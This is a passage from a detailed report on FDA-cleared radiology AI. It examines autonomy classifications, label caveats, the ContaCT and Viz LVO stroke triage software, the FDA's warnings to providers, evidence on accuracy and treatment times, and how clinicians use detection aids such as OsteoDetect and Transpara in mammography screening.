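The Macquarie label can mislead in the other direction. It covers both ContaCT and IDx-DR, although a specialist who receives a ContaCT stroke alert must open the full scan before deciding on care, while a general practitioner who receives an IDx-DR result may refer the patient without reading the photographs. Someone who took "autonomous decision" literally might think the stroke alert needed no checking. The types used by McNamara and colleagues are clearer for clinicians here because they separate triage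 software from autonomous devices.

Triage programs differ in how forcefully they intervene, which neither classification captures. ContaCT sends an alert to a specialist's phone. Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage, which looks for fluid or air around the lungs on chest X-rays, only makes its result available at the radiologist's workstation for sorting the list of unread images, according to its indications, which Innolitics reproduces. The software has no effect if the radiologist ignores the result and reads the images in order of arrival.

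### What the software shows the clinician

McNamara and colleagues also recorded whether each product's main result was binary (suspicious or not), a category (low, medium or high suspicion) or a numerical score (such as 1 to 10). Binary results were by far the most common because most products were triage software or detection aids, which either flag something or don't. Numerical scores were about three times as common as categories.

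A binary result doesn't show how close a case was to the threshold. ContaCT's threshold is 60 mm, so a vessel traced for 59 mm produces the same alert as one traced for 20 mm. A small measurement error could have caused the 59 mm alert, and a specialist who could see the measurement would know to doubt it.

Some products also display supporting information that researchers call an explanation. The most common explanation was the location of the finding, shown by a box or a coloured map. Five products described the finding in words, such as "round", and five gave measurements, such as a size of 2 cm. One showed similar images from its training data. None used counterfactuals, which show the user which features mattered by altering the image just enough to change the software's answer.

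The largest group of products gave no explanation. This group must include at least the 59% of products (about 61 of the 104) that are triage software, since triage software doesn't offer any. The FDA's definition of triage software rules out pointing to a location, so the radiologist has to search everywhere. This fits the instruction to read the whole scan.

Even among the other products, the number with an explanation depends on a generous definition. A detection aid's mark counts as an explanation because it gives the location, but the mark is also the aid's main result. A radiologist who sees a box around what looks like normal tissue learns where the software found something suspicious, but not why. Products that provide words, measurements or comparison images give her more information for judging the result, though it takes experiments to show whether that leads to better decisions.

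### How the mix has changed

*Role of AI in clinical decision-making* (2025) extends the Macquarie team's analysis to 104 devices that the FDA let onto the market between May 2021 and April 2023. (That McNamara and colleagues also had 104 products is a coincidence.)

| Level of autonomy | Up to February 2020 (49 devices) | May 2021 to April 2023 (104 devices) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assistive | 47% | 52% |
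| Autonomous information | 24% | 27% |
| Autonomous decision | 29% | 21% |

The share of autonomous decisions fell by eight percentage points, but this could easily be chance because the earlier sample had only 49 devices. The follow-up interprets the large share of assistive devices as a sign of caution about AI in clinical decisions. That may be right, but 103 of the 104 devices went through the 510(k) route, where makers have good reason to repeat their predicates' caveats. Such repetition would keep the share high even if nobody had reconsidered how much autonomy was safe.

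More recent counts use other categories. Rowe and colleagues sorted the entries on the FDA's January 2026 list by function. Interpretation of images and signals accounted for 57.5%, decision support and prediction for 28.0%, treatment planning for 7.7%, measurement for 5.7% and workflow for 1.1%. These figures can't be converted into levels of autonomy because the decision-support category combines triage alerts with risk scores, and the interpretation category combines software that looks for tumours with software that only sharpens images.

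Alshahrani counted 1,195 separate devices on the longer list, which covers decisions up to June 2026, after merging repeat listings. About a quarter of the list's entries (399) were under codes for imaging equipment, such as ultrasound machines and CT and MRI scanners. The AI in these machines typically reduces noise, reconstructs images, positions the patient or takes measurements. Much of this work belongs to the acquisition stage, which contained only four of the 49 devices in the Macquarie team's first sample. The codes are only an approximation because a few of the entries are accessories, not scanners.

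AI built into a scanner often gives the clinician no separate result to accept or reject, so questions about trust and reliance are hard to apply to it. A radiologist who reads a cleaned-up scan relies on the software whether or not she knows it is there. Alshahrani suggests that such AI may be less visible to users than standalone programs, but notes that nobody has studied this directly.

No one seems to have counted the devices cleared after April 2023 by level of autonomy, partly because someone has to read the public summaries one at a time. Kavishwar and Lotter (2026) point out in *FDA AI Search* that the FDA's databases hold little information about each device and that the summaries are PDFs without a search function. They built a website that uses a language model to extract each device's features and match them to a user's query. In *Applying LLMs for analysis of AI/ML medical device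 approvals*, do Amaral, Wang and Magrabi at Macquarie tested whether language models could take over the analysis of the FDA's documents. Hospitals comparing the intended uses of rival products have the same problem with the summaries as researchers do.

### What the caveats require of a clinician

The Macquarie team collected examples of the statements that made a device assistive. They sound alike, but they require different things.

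| Wording in the indications | What the clinician has to do |
| --- | --- |
| Scored events are "subject to verification by a qualified clinician" | Check each label that the software has put on the recording |
| Not for use "without the original CT series" | Open the original scan as well as the software's version |
| Significant only with "healthcare provider over-read" and other patient data | Interpret the recording personally and consider the rest of the case |
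| Not for use "in lieu of full patient evaluation" | Evaluate the patient as usual |
| An "additional input to standard diagnostic pathways" | Carry out the usual diagnostic work anyway |
| Not to be "solely relied on to make or confirm a diagnosis" | Have some other basis for the diagnosis |
| Not intended for "diagnostic purposes" | Leave the output out of the diagnosis |
| The clinician "retains the ultimate responsibility" for the diagnosis | Nothing specific |

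A hospital can check whether clinicians follow the more concrete of these instructions. For example, its image archive may record whether a radiologist opened the original CT series. The hospital can't use logs to check a statement that the doctor retains ultimate responsibility, because it assigns responsibility without describing a step.

The concrete instructions can also take the most work to follow. The instructions for EnsoSleep, which labels sleep stages and breathing pauses, require users to verify the events it scores. Sleep laboratories usually score a recording in 30-second stretches, so an eight-hour night has 960. A technician who checked each one carefully would repeat much of the work the software was meant to save, while skimming is faster but may miss the software's mistakes.

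The instruction not to rely "solely" on the software is the weakest of the conditions, because almost any second piece of evidence satisfies it. Suppose software marks a fracture on a wrist X-ray, and the doctor remembers that the patient's wrist is sore. She now has two reasons to diagnose a fracture, but she still hasn't looked carefully at the X-ray. An instruction to examine the unmarked image first would be much harder to satisfy by accident.

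Several of the caveats also include little guidance on what to do when the software finds nothing. In its De Novo decision on OsteoDetect, which marks wrist fractures, the FDA recognised the risk that users would rely too heavily on the absence of a mark and miss a fracture they would otherwise have found. A doctor who sends a patient home after the software marks nothing might not think she is making or confirming a diagnosis, so the usual wording might not seem to apply to her. But the requirement to interpret the recording personally applies whatever the software finds.

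All the instructions to verify or confirm add a new task for clinicians, quality control of the software. The Macquarie team suggests that devices whose results clinicians must double-check may be less helpful than those whose results they can act on. But double-checking can be worth the time if the software finds things the clinician would have missed, which the team names as the main benefit of assistive devices. The case for it is weaker when the software is meant to save labour, as in sleep scoring.

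The team also warns against using a caveat to judge how trustworthy a device is. The wording may come from laws on who is allowed to diagnose or from concern about liability, neither of which is related to the error rate, so ContaCT and the apparently more sensitive Methinks CTA Stroke can carry the same caveats. The lack of a caveat doesn't show that a device is accurate either. The Macquarie team found no caveats in the indications for software that cleans up scans. This software gives the clinician no finding to confirm, but it could still blur a small lesion.

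## Triage software: moving a scan up the queue without diagnosing it

Triage software changes when a doctor looks at a scan. More than half of the image-reading products that McNamara and colleagues counted work this way. These products are labelled on the assumption that a radiologist or another imaging physician will read every scan in full, flagged or not.

### From the scanner to the radiologist

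A hospital that uses ContaCT sends each CT angiogram to the radiologist's queue and a copy to Viz.AI's server. According to the FDA's De Novo summary, as reproduced by Innolitics, the software first filters out scans that are incomplete or of unacceptable technical quality. If it suspects a blockage in one of the remaining scans, it alerts specialists whom the hospital has authorised in advance. In the 2018 test, the alert went out 7.3 minutes after the scan on average, and nearly all of that was processing time. The specialist should then open the full images, while the radiologist reads the original on the usual schedule.

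Other programs reorder the radiologist's own list. Annalise Enterprise, from Harrison.ai, looks for recent strokes on brain CTs taken without contrast dye. When it finds one, it notifies the hospital's image management system, which can move the scan up. The FDA's March 2026 clearance includes the company's assurance that the program never lowers a scan's existing priority.

A specialist who gets no alert can't tell from that alone why the software flagged nothing. The software may have analysed the scan and found no sign of disease, or it may have been unable to process the scan. The disease may also be in an area the software isn't meant to cover. Annalise Enterprise's indications, for example, exclude strokes in the brainstem.

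### Why the output stops at a flag

The regulation for triage software (section 892.2080 in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules) bars the software from marking the image or removing a scan from the queue. It also requires the software to run in parallel with standard care, "which remains the default option for all cases". Under the FDA's definition of the product code, the software provides no information from its analysis other than triage and notification. These limits protect the full reading. An arrow on the image could draw the radiologist's attention away from everything else, and if a scan left the queue, a radiologist couldn't catch what the software had missed.

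The limits on triage software also reduce what a company has to prove. Under section 892.2090, which covers software that marks and characterises findings, the maker must show that the software helps its intended users detect or diagnose better. Triage software doesn't require this evidence, so Viz.AI could rely on stored scans and a comparison of notification times. A company that limited its software to flagging scans for purely commercial reasons would end up with the same product as one that did so for safety.

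The phone preview is harder to keep within these limits. The indications allow it for information only, which makes sense because compression can remove fine detail and a phone screen is small. But the app lets the specialist scroll through the scan, adjust the contrast, zoom in and change the slice thickness, which are the basic tools for reading a scan. A specialist who can see an obvious blockage on the phone will probably form an opinion from the preview, despite the indications.

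The timing evidence has a related weakness, because only 85 of the 300 radiology reports in Viz.AI's test recorded when the radiologist notified a specialist. Of those, 44 described blockages that ContaCT correctly flagged. For these 44, the average time to notification was 58.7 minutes in ordinary practice and 7.3 minutes with the software. The FDA accepted that this selection might bias the result but considered the difference too large for the bias to matter.

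However, a radiologist who phones has already read the scan, whereas a specialist who receives an alert still has to read the scan or wait for someone else to. Some of the 51 minutes saved is therefore spent confirming the finding.

### Sorting scans and ruling out strokes

In the first section's example, ContaCT analysed 1,000 scans, 100 of them with a blockage. It correctly flagged 88, missed 12 and raised 94 false alarms. A blockage in one scan in ten is a plausible rate. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence–Powered Identification of Large-Vessel Occlusions in a Comprehensive Stroke Center* reports a blockage in 75 of 1,167 consecutive scans (6.4%) from 2018 and 2019. Viz.AI's software detected 61 of those 75.

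Suppose a radiologist has all 1,000 scans in one pile and reads the 182 flagged ones first. Those scans will include 88 of the 100 blockages. If she read in order of arrival, the first 182 scans would include only about 18. On average, reading flagged scans first would move a scan with a blockage from about 500th place to about 150th. About half the flags can be wrong and the software can still be very useful for deciding which scans to read first, because a flagged scan is about 33 times as likely to show a blockage as an unflagged one.

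The 12 missed patients do worse than they would without the software. Their scans come after all the flagged ones, at about the 590th place on average. A program that never lowers a scan's priority has the same effect, since other scans overtake the unflagged ones. The De Novo summary treats a missed blockage as harmless because standard care continues undisturbed, which is more plausible for a phone alert than for a program that reorders the list. (Real queues are far shorter than 1,000 scans. If only two are waiting, the order matters much less.)

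If a doctor used the lack of a flag to rule out a blockage, they would be wrong about 12 of the 818 unflagged scans, or about 1.5%. That figure is low mainly because nine in ten patients had no blockage. If a patient's symptoms are so typical that the doctor puts the chance of a blockage at 50%, the lack of a flag lowers it only to about 12%. About one in eight such patients would still have a blocked artery, and would go without treatment if the doctor stopped looking.

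### The FDA's letter to health care providers

On 11 April 2022 the FDA wrote to health care providers about software that triages scans for large vessel occlusion. Information from real-world use suggested that providers "may not be aware of the intended use of these devices", and the agency warned that misuse could lead to misdiagnosis, injury or death. It made five recommendations:

- Remember that the software only flags suspected findings, and never use it to replace an imaging physician's interpretation.
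- Recognise that it cannot rule out a blockage, so an unflagged scan may still show one.
- Recognise that it can improve workflow when used for prioritisation.
- Recognise that unflagged scans stay in the queue and that an imaging physician still interprets them.
- Know which vessels the software was designed and tested for, and consult the latest labelling or the manufacturer if in doubt.

In the letter, the FDA also clarified its 2018 press release, which had said only that doctors should not "solely" rely on ContaCT for a diagnosis. The agency now said that providers should not rely on such software for "any diagnostic decisions".

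The FDA said it was working with manufacturers to inform providers. It was also continuing to evaluate imaging AI in clinical use, where performance may not match the premarket data. It encouraged providers to report suspected harm through MedWatch, its voluntary reporting system.

The FDA did not say what kind of information it had, how many cases of misuse it knew of, which products or hospitals they involved, or whether any patient had been harmed. Public incident reports don't identify these cases either. The letter shows that the agency was worried enough to write to the whole profession, but not how common the misuse was.

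On 26 July 2023 the FDA updated its letter to cite a new study of the software's accuracy but left the recommendations unchanged. Some newer labels include the warning about ruling out disease. The indications for Annalise Enterprise include a warning that the absence of a notification should not be viewed as excluding a stroke, and the label of its predicate, Rapid NCCT Stroke, has similar wording. ContaCT's indications do not include this warning. The letter may have prompted the change, but both newer programs read plain CTs, which show blocked arteries less clearly than angiograms do, so the companies had good reason to add the warning anyway.

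### Accuracy at two stroke centres

*Real-World Performance of Large Vessel Occlusion … Algorithms* (Kunst and colleagues, 2023), the study that the FDA added, compared the results of two cleared programs with the original radiology reports. It used consecutive CT angiograms from "code stroke" emergencies at two hospitals, each using a different program. Most blockages that doctors treat are in the internal carotid artery or in M1, the first stretch of the middle cerebral artery, and fewer are in M2, the next stretch.

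| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scans | 704 | 642 |
| Scans with no result from the software | 79 (11%) | 20 (3%) |
| Maker's reported sensitivity | 97% | 87.8% |
| Maker's reported specificity | 95.6% | 89.6% |
| Specificity, internal carotid and M1 | 91.9% | 97.9% |
| Sensitivity, internal carotid and M1 | 85.3% | 90.7% |
| Sensitivity with M2 included | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Sensitivity with all proximal vessels included | 59.9% | 59.4% |

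The maker's figures for the program at hospital B are identical to ContaCT's, so that program was very probably Viz.AI's. It did slightly better in the two main arteries than the company had reported. The sensitivity of the program at hospital A was almost 12 percentage points below its maker's figure.

Both programs did much worse once the team counted other vessels. At hospital B's detection rate of 59.4%, the software would miss about 41 of the 100 blockages in the earlier example instead of 12. Some of these would be treatable. In a Houston trial of the same company's software, doctors removed clots from 243 patients, 51 of whom (21%) had an M2 blockage.

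The FDA's advice to find out which vessels the software covers was also hard to follow at these hospitals. The maker of hospital B's software had not said which vessels its accuracy figures covered. The maker of hospital A's software named the internal carotid and middle cerebral arteries. M2 is part of the middle cerebral artery, so a doctor could reasonably have expected good results there.

The true figures may be even lower, because a blockage that the radiologist overlooked would not count as one the software missed. Viz.AI's 2018 test excluded scans with metal artefacts, missing slices, slices thicker than 0.625 mm or no visible contrast dye, which are difficulties that arise in real practice.

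*AI software detection of large vessel occlusion stroke on CT angiography* (2023) also found that Viz LVO, as ContaCT is now called, is weaker in smaller vessels. The software detected 93% of M1 blockages but only 49% of M2 blockages. Within M2, it detected 58% of those near the start and 28% of those further along. *Diagnostic Test Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Large Vessel Occlusion*, a meta-analysis from April 2026, pooled 11 studies of several programs and found a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 95%. The results varied so much between studies that a hospital can't assume the average applies to its own software.

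The largest recent comparison, DUEL, covered 1,589 consecutive code strokes and appeared in the *American Journal of Neuroradiology* in May 2026. NeurologyLive had earlier reported that RapidAI's software identified 98% of the blockages and Viz LVO identified 74%. RapidAI promotes the study on its website as independent evidence, and a hospital choosing between the two should want another team to repeat it. If the gap is real, the absence of an alert is much stronger evidence against a blockage with RapidAI's software than with Viz LVO.

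### When the alert arrives before the radiologist's reading

Ordinarily, a radiologist finds a blocked artery and tells a specialist. With triage software, the alert usually reaches the stroke team before they hear from the radiologist. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023), which reports the Houston trial, notes that in many cases the alert arrived even before the scan was available on the hospital's clinical viewer. A specialist following the indications would then have had to wait to open the full images, with a copy of the scan already on their phone. The paper says the app lets users "verify imaging findings" on the phone, although the indications limit how phone images may be used.

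The American College of Radiology (ACR, 2023), radiologists' professional body, warned that the fast alerts could cut the radiologist out before anyone has validated the result. It wrote that doctors may also mistake a triage result for a diagnosis, because the apps carry "minimal to no warning" that the results are for triage only. It considered the danger greatest where no expert radiologist can read the scan straight away.

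The ACR has an interest in keeping radiologists involved, and it gives no count of cases. But its members took part in Kunst's study, along with researchers from the FDA, which funded the work. The ACR's account also fits how some stroke researchers write about the software. *AI software detection of large vessel occlusion stroke on CT angiography* concludes that Viz LVO is "a useful adjunct tool in stroke diagnostics" and praises its high negative predictive value. The FDA listed use of the software as an adjunct for diagnosis among the risks when it created the category.

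Specialists have a serious reason to act on the phone alert before viewing the full images. The De Novo summary cites research in which each minute saved before treatment gave patients an average of 4.2 extra days of healthy life. On that estimate, a patient loses about six weeks of healthy life during a ten-minute wait for the full images. A specialist could start assembling the treatment team on the alert and send the team away if the full images show nothing. Even this may go beyond the indications, which require her to view the images before making any "care-related decisions or requests".

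A Spanish stroke network went further and made the software part of its transfer decisions. In *CATalyze-AI* (2026), Olive-Gadea, Rizzo and colleagues studied two hospitals that cannot remove clots themselves and rely on remote neurologists. If the software found a high probability of a blockage on a plain CT, the team encouraged the neurologist to transfer the patient without waiting for an angiogram, as long as the neurologist also thought the patient might benefit. Of the flagged patients who were transferred, 66% had their clots removed. The software, from Methinks, had European approval, whereas the FDA-cleared product described earlier reads only angiograms. In the United States, the label of Rapid NCCT Stroke, which also looks for blockages on plain CTs, states that every patient should have an angiogram whatever the software finds.

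### Whether faster alerts lead to faster treatment

The Houston trial provides the strongest evidence of benefit. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues introduced Viz.AI's software at four stroke centres between January 2021 and February 2022, one hospital at a time, in random order except that the academic hospital went last. This design makes it easier to separate the software's effect from the general improvement in stroke care over time. The main measure was the time from a patient's arrival until doctors began thrombectomy, which removes the clot through an artery.

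After adjustment for age, sex and severity, patients treated with the software in place waited 11.2 minutes less (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2). The median wait fell from 100 minutes to 88. The gain is worthwhile, but much smaller than the 51 minutes in Viz.AI's test. Once notified, the team still has to evaluate the patient, assemble and prepare for the procedure.

The trial did not show that patients recovered better. At 90 days, 32% of patients in the earlier group and 42% in the later group could live independently, but chance could easily explain that difference in a trial of this size. Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, and the team had no clear explanation. Eleven minutes seems unlikely to account for such a large drop, and the later group also had somewhat fewer blockages of the internal carotid artery.

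The gain may have come from something other than the AI's reading of the scans. The app also put the whole stroke team into one group conversation, and doctors knew that colleagues could see how quickly they responded. All three changes arrived together, so the trial can't separate their effects. *Artificial Intelligence for Computer-Aided Detection in Endovascular Interventions*, a March 2026 review, likewise suggests that the benefit may come partly from faster notification and coordination. A trial that gave one group of hospitals the messaging app without the algorithm would help settle this.

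The trial also included only patients who had a thrombectomy, so its results don't cover patients whose blockage the software missed and who never reached treatment, or the effect of false alarms on everyone else. The researchers counted how many people used the app each week but did not report whether specialists opened the full images before deciding on treatment.

Several before-and-after studies report similar or larger gains. *Artificial intelligence in transitional care*, a January 2026 review, summarises one with 262 patients in which treatment at the main hospital began 15 minutes sooner and transfers from outlying hospitals took 37 minutes less. *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* (Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which has a co-author from Viz.ai, also reports faster treatment in a study of 222 patients. Such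 studies probably overstate the software's effect, because stroke centres are always trying to shorten these times and would have improved somewhat without it.

The Spanish study, published in July 2026, found no benefit on its main measure. Olive-Gadea and colleagues compared 129 patients transferred before the software came into use with 136 transferred afterwards. The time from arrival to the transfer request barely changed, falling by an adjusted 2.4 minutes (95% confidence interval from 6.2 minutes shorter to 4.5 minutes longer). Recovery at 90 days was also similar.

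However, the time from first reaching a hospital to starting thrombectomy was about 31 minutes shorter in the later group. The share of patients who had an angiogram at the local hospital rose from 28% to 81%, although the team had hoped the software would reduce the need for angiograms there. Fewer patients then needed another scan after transfer, which may explain much of the time saved. It is unclear whether the software led the hospitals to change their scanning habits.

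False alarms may reduce any benefit over time. *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery*, a June 2026 review, reports false notifications in up to 20% to 30% of cases and warns that doctors may become desensitised to them. That figure makes more sense as a share of alerts than of scans, since only about 8% and 2% of scans without a blockage in the two main arteries set off an alert at Kunst's hospitals.

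These stroke results don't directly apply to software that looks for bleeding in the brain or clots in the lungs. If such software only reorders a radiologist's list, it can't save time by bringing in a specialist early or connecting the team in one conversation. Its benefit depends on how long scans wait, so it could help a great deal at a hospital with a backlog of several hours but would help little where radiologists already read every emergency scan within minutes.

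## Detection and diagnosis aids: when the reader looks at the software's marks

Triage software finishes running before the radiologist opens the scan, but detection and diagnosis aids are used during the reading, so their makers have to decide when the reader should see the marks or scores. Seeing them at the start rather than the end may change how a radiologist searches the image.

### Two reading orders

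In *second reading*, the clinician reads the image unaided before looking at the software's output. For a mammogram, the steps are:

1. The radiologist opens the images without marks, searches both breasts and decides which places look suspicious.
2. She turns on the marks.
3. She goes back to each marked place and decides whether it changes her opinion.
4. If she found something suspicious that the software did not mark, she keeps her finding.

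A radiologist who follows these steps can add a finding because of the software but never drop one. Reading this way takes longer, since she does all her usual work and then checks the marks.

In concurrent reading, the marks are available from the start. The radiologist still has to judge each mark and search the unmarked parts of the image, but she never has to form an opinion without the software. A mark may draw her attention to a cancer she would have missed, or distract her so that she misses one elsewhere. Laboratory studies have found that wrong output can sway even experienced mammogram readers.

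(Neither term means the same as *double reading*, the European practice of having two radiologists read every screening mammogram.)

The order varies between cleared devices:

| Device | When the clinician sees the output | Wording in the label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transpara, mammograms | During the reading | A "concurrent reading aid" |
| OsteoDetect, wrist X-rays | Alongside the original images | Output not to serve as "the primary interpretation" |
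| GI Genius, colonoscopy | Live, during the examination | "Not intended to replace clinical decision making" |
| Paige Prostate, biopsy slides | "After initial diagnostic review" | Output "should not be used as the primary diagnosis" |

Transpara, from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, marks suspicious regions and scores both the regions and the whole examination. Its indications in the US government's device database (AccessGUDID, *DEVICE: Transpara*) cover ordinary mammograms and tomosynthesis. They do not require clinicians to read the images without the software first.

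During a colonoscopy, the doctor inspects the bowel wall through a camera while slowly withdrawing it. GI Genius, which the FDA authorised in 2021, draws a green square on the live video around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor has little choice but to see these marks during her own inspection, because inspecting unaided first would mean going over the bowel twice. She looks more closely at anything marked and decides whether to remove tissue for the laboratory. She also has to keep searching when no square appears, because the software can't mark a polyp hidden from the camera behind a fold.

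*Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, names colonoscopy and breast screening as the areas where AI has the strongest evidence of benefit. In the trial behind GI Genius's authorisation, doctors found cancers or adenomas (polyps that can become cancerous) in 55.1% of 136 patients with the software and 42.0% of 127 without it. Those doctors used the software's live marks as the label describes. The result does not show whether doctors who get used to the marks become worse at finding polyps without them.

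Paige Prostate, also authorised in 2021, keeps the older order, in which the pathologist first reviews the scanned slide of a prostate biopsy. If the software finds tissue that looks like cancer, it then marks the single most suspicious location, and the pathologist goes back to examine it. If it marks no location, her own review still has to support the diagnosis.

### The first mammography programs

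Computer-aided detection (CAD) in mammography was originally meant for second reading, in which the radiologist reads the mammogram before looking at the software's marks. The FDA approved the first such program, R2 Technology's ImageChecker, in 1998. Its label described marks that would draw the radiologist's attention to parts of the mammogram "after the initial reading has been completed". Medicare increased its payments for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

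Two large studies then looked at CAD in ordinary US practice. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) covered 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities in three states from 1998 to 2002. Seven of the facilities introduced CAD during that time. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) compared digital mammograms read between 2003 and 2009, 495,818 with CAD and 129,807 without it.

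| | Fenton, before CAD | Fenton, after CAD | Lehman, without CAD | Lehman, with CAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

At the seven facilities in Fenton's study, the fall in specificity meant about 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 women without cancer. Biopsies rose by almost 20%. Chance could easily explain the small gains in sensitivity and cancers found. Lehman's team found no benefit in specificity, sensitivity or cancers found.

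One possible explanation is that radiologists did not follow the labelled order. They might have turned the marks on early, or dismissed an area they had found suspicious because the software had not marked it. Neither study recorded when radiologists looked at the marks, so we can judge this explanation only by how well it fits the numbers.

Fenton's team found many more false alarms and hardly any more cancers, which could happen even if radiologists read the images before looking at the software's marks, as intended. Radiologists who follow that order can only add findings, so they should call back more women and find at least as many cancers as before. If most of the added findings are harmless, false alarms will rise much more than the number of cancers detected.

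Lehman's results are harder to reconcile with perfect compliance. Among 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without, the odds of detecting a cancer that was present were about half as high with CAD (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). Marks that can only add findings should not lower sensitivity. But a radiologist could have followed the labelled order and still missed more cancers if she read less carefully the first time because she knew the software would check after her.

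The drop may have another cause, since the mammograms weren't randomly assigned and the confidence interval almost reaches 1. Departures from the label could have contributed to Lehman's result, but software with too many false marks is enough to explain why CAD helped so little in either study. Both studies predate current software, so they can't show how accurate it is.

### A wrist X-ray labelled "not detected"

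By 2018 the FDA was authorising new detection aids for concurrent reading. One of them, OsteoDetect from Imagen Technologies, is designed to detect fractures at the wrist end of the radius, one of the two forearm bones. Its intended users include family doctors and emergency staff as well as radiologists.

According to the FDA's decision summary, as reproduced by Innolitics, the software makes a copy of each X-ray and places it next to the original. If the software finds a fracture, it draws a box around the fracture and prints "Distal Radius Fracture: DETECTED". Otherwise, it prints "Distal Radius Fracture: NOT DETECTED". The user should review both versions before deciding, and should check the original for every other suspected problem.

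When the software detects no fracture, it prints "NOT DETECTED", which makes the missing mark look like a test result. The software checks only the radius, so the message can be correct even when another bone in the wrist is broken. It also misses some radius fractures. In a test on 1,000 images, about 4% of those in which it detected no fracture had one.

The FDA had foreseen that users might rely too heavily on a missing mark, and it chose several controls to reduce this and the device's other risks:

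- The maker must test the software alone and show that the intended users detect or diagnose better with it.
- The labelling must describe the reading order and how to interpret the output.
- The labelling must also describe the intended users, any training materials, the test results and the situations in which the software may fail.

OsteoDetect's manual requires clinicians to know the warnings and the main accuracy figures. Each copy of an X-ray carries a message that the software has analysed it, with instructions for finding the labelling.

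To show that OsteoDetect helps its users, Imagen had 24 clinicians read 200 cases twice, once with the software and once without, at least a month apart. Clinicians missed the fracture in 540 of 2,136 readings of fractured wrists without the software, and in 421 of 2,136 with it. Sensitivity rose from 74.7% to 80.3% and specificity from 88.9% to 91.4%.

The overall improvement doesn't show whether any readers relied too heavily on the absence of a mark. Suppose the software had helped readers find 200 extra fractures but made them miss 81 that they would have found unaided. The number of missed fractures would still have fallen by 119. To measure the risk that the FDA named, Imagen would have had to report readers' results separately for the fractures that the software missed, and the public summary has no such figures.

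Clinicians in the study probably had the opposite problem, dismissing a good number of correct boxes. The software alone flagged 92.1% of the images that showed a fracture, while clinicians using it found only 80.3% of the fractures. The gap is approximate because the two tests counted fractures differently.

Only one of Imagen's two studies tested readers using the software; the other, on 1,000 images, measured the software alone. The FDA's announcement of the decision nevertheless claimed that both showed readers doing better with it. The special control requires better performance "when used in accordance with the instructions for use", so a maker can meet it without testing what happens when a hurried doctor reads "NOT DETECTED" and barely glances at the original image.

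### Whether following the instructions saves any time

Screening radiologists interpret hundreds of images a week, most without any sign of cancer, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes. Saving them time is one of the main attractions of AI. But detection aids, like sleep-scoring software, save little time when the reader checks everything as instructed, and skipping the unmarked parts goes against the label.

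Concurrent reading can partly avoid this dilemma. A tomosynthesis examination contains many slices, and the radiologist can use a mark to go straight to the one she needs. A score may also help her settle a doubtful case sooner. She could save time in both ways and still look at everything.

If marks save time mainly by helping with navigation, they should save more on tomosynthesis than on ordinary mammograms, which have only a few images. The measured times fit this. Innolitics' *K181704* summarises a study of 14 US radiologists and 240 ordinary mammograms, done for Transpara's first US clearance. With the software, the radiologists' accuracy improved slightly, from 0.866 to 0.886 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Detection of Breast Cancer with Mammography* (Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2019), which appears to describe the same study, reports reading times of 146 seconds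 per case unaided and 149 seconds with the software.

*Improving Accuracy and Efficiency with Concurrent Use of Artificial Intelligence for Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Conant et al., 2019) tested an early version of ProFound AI with 24 radiologists. With the software, their average reading time fell from 64.1 to 30.4 seconds, and their accuracy rose. AuntMinnie's *ScreenPoint gets FDA nod for Transpara 3D* reports that ScreenPoint's own study of Transpara on tomosynthesis also found better accuracy, with a reading time of about 35 seconds.

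The gain is smaller for prostate MRI, which also produces many slices. *Practical applications of AI in body imaging* (Mervak, Fried and colleagues, 2025) cites a fall in median reading time from 103 to 81 seconds. At that rate, a radiologist who reads 20 of these scans in a day saves about seven minutes. Some prostate programs also measure the gland and help with the report, so part of the saving may come from those tasks rather than the search for cancer.

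Radiologists who follow the instructions could therefore still save time, at least on images with many slices. But a shorter reading time could mean either that a radiologist navigates the images faster or that she looks less carefully at unmarked areas. The readers in these studies also had good reason to stay alert, because they knew they were being tested and a large share of the cases had cancer. In ordinary screening, more than 99 in 100 mammograms show no cancer, so skimming the unmarked ones is far more tempting.

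ScreenPoint Medical's *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography* (2026) comes close to recommending quicker reading. It explains that where one radiologist reads each mammogram, as in the United States, the cleared use can improve workflow only by reducing reading time, for example by "more quickly reviewing unmarked, Low Risk exams". The indications set no minimum reading time, so quicker review does not necessarily violate them. But the OsteoDetect summary lists the risk that readers will look less carefully because there is no mark.

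The company supports its suggestion with an estimate that more than 99.8% of the low-risk examinations in a large Swedish trial were free of cancer. But about 99.2% of all the women in the trial's AI group were free of cancer, so a low-risk score lowers the estimated chance of cancer from about 8 in 1,000 to less than 2 in 1,000. That is a good reason to spend more time on other mammograms, but it doesn't show that a quick look at a low-risk one is enough.

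Larger reductions in workload require radiologists to do fewer readings. In AITIC, a Spanish trial described by ScreenPoint, no radiologist read the mammograms that Transpara classed as low risk, and two radiologists read each of the others with AI support. The workload fell by 63.6%. ScreenPoint acknowledges that the FDA has not cleared this use.

### What the Swedish trial tested

ScreenPoint's estimate is based on MASAI, the largest randomised trial of AI in breast screening. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to one of two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk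 score from 1 to 10, which determined what happened next.

| Risk score | Radiologists | Marks on the image | Special instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–7 (low) | One | None | None |
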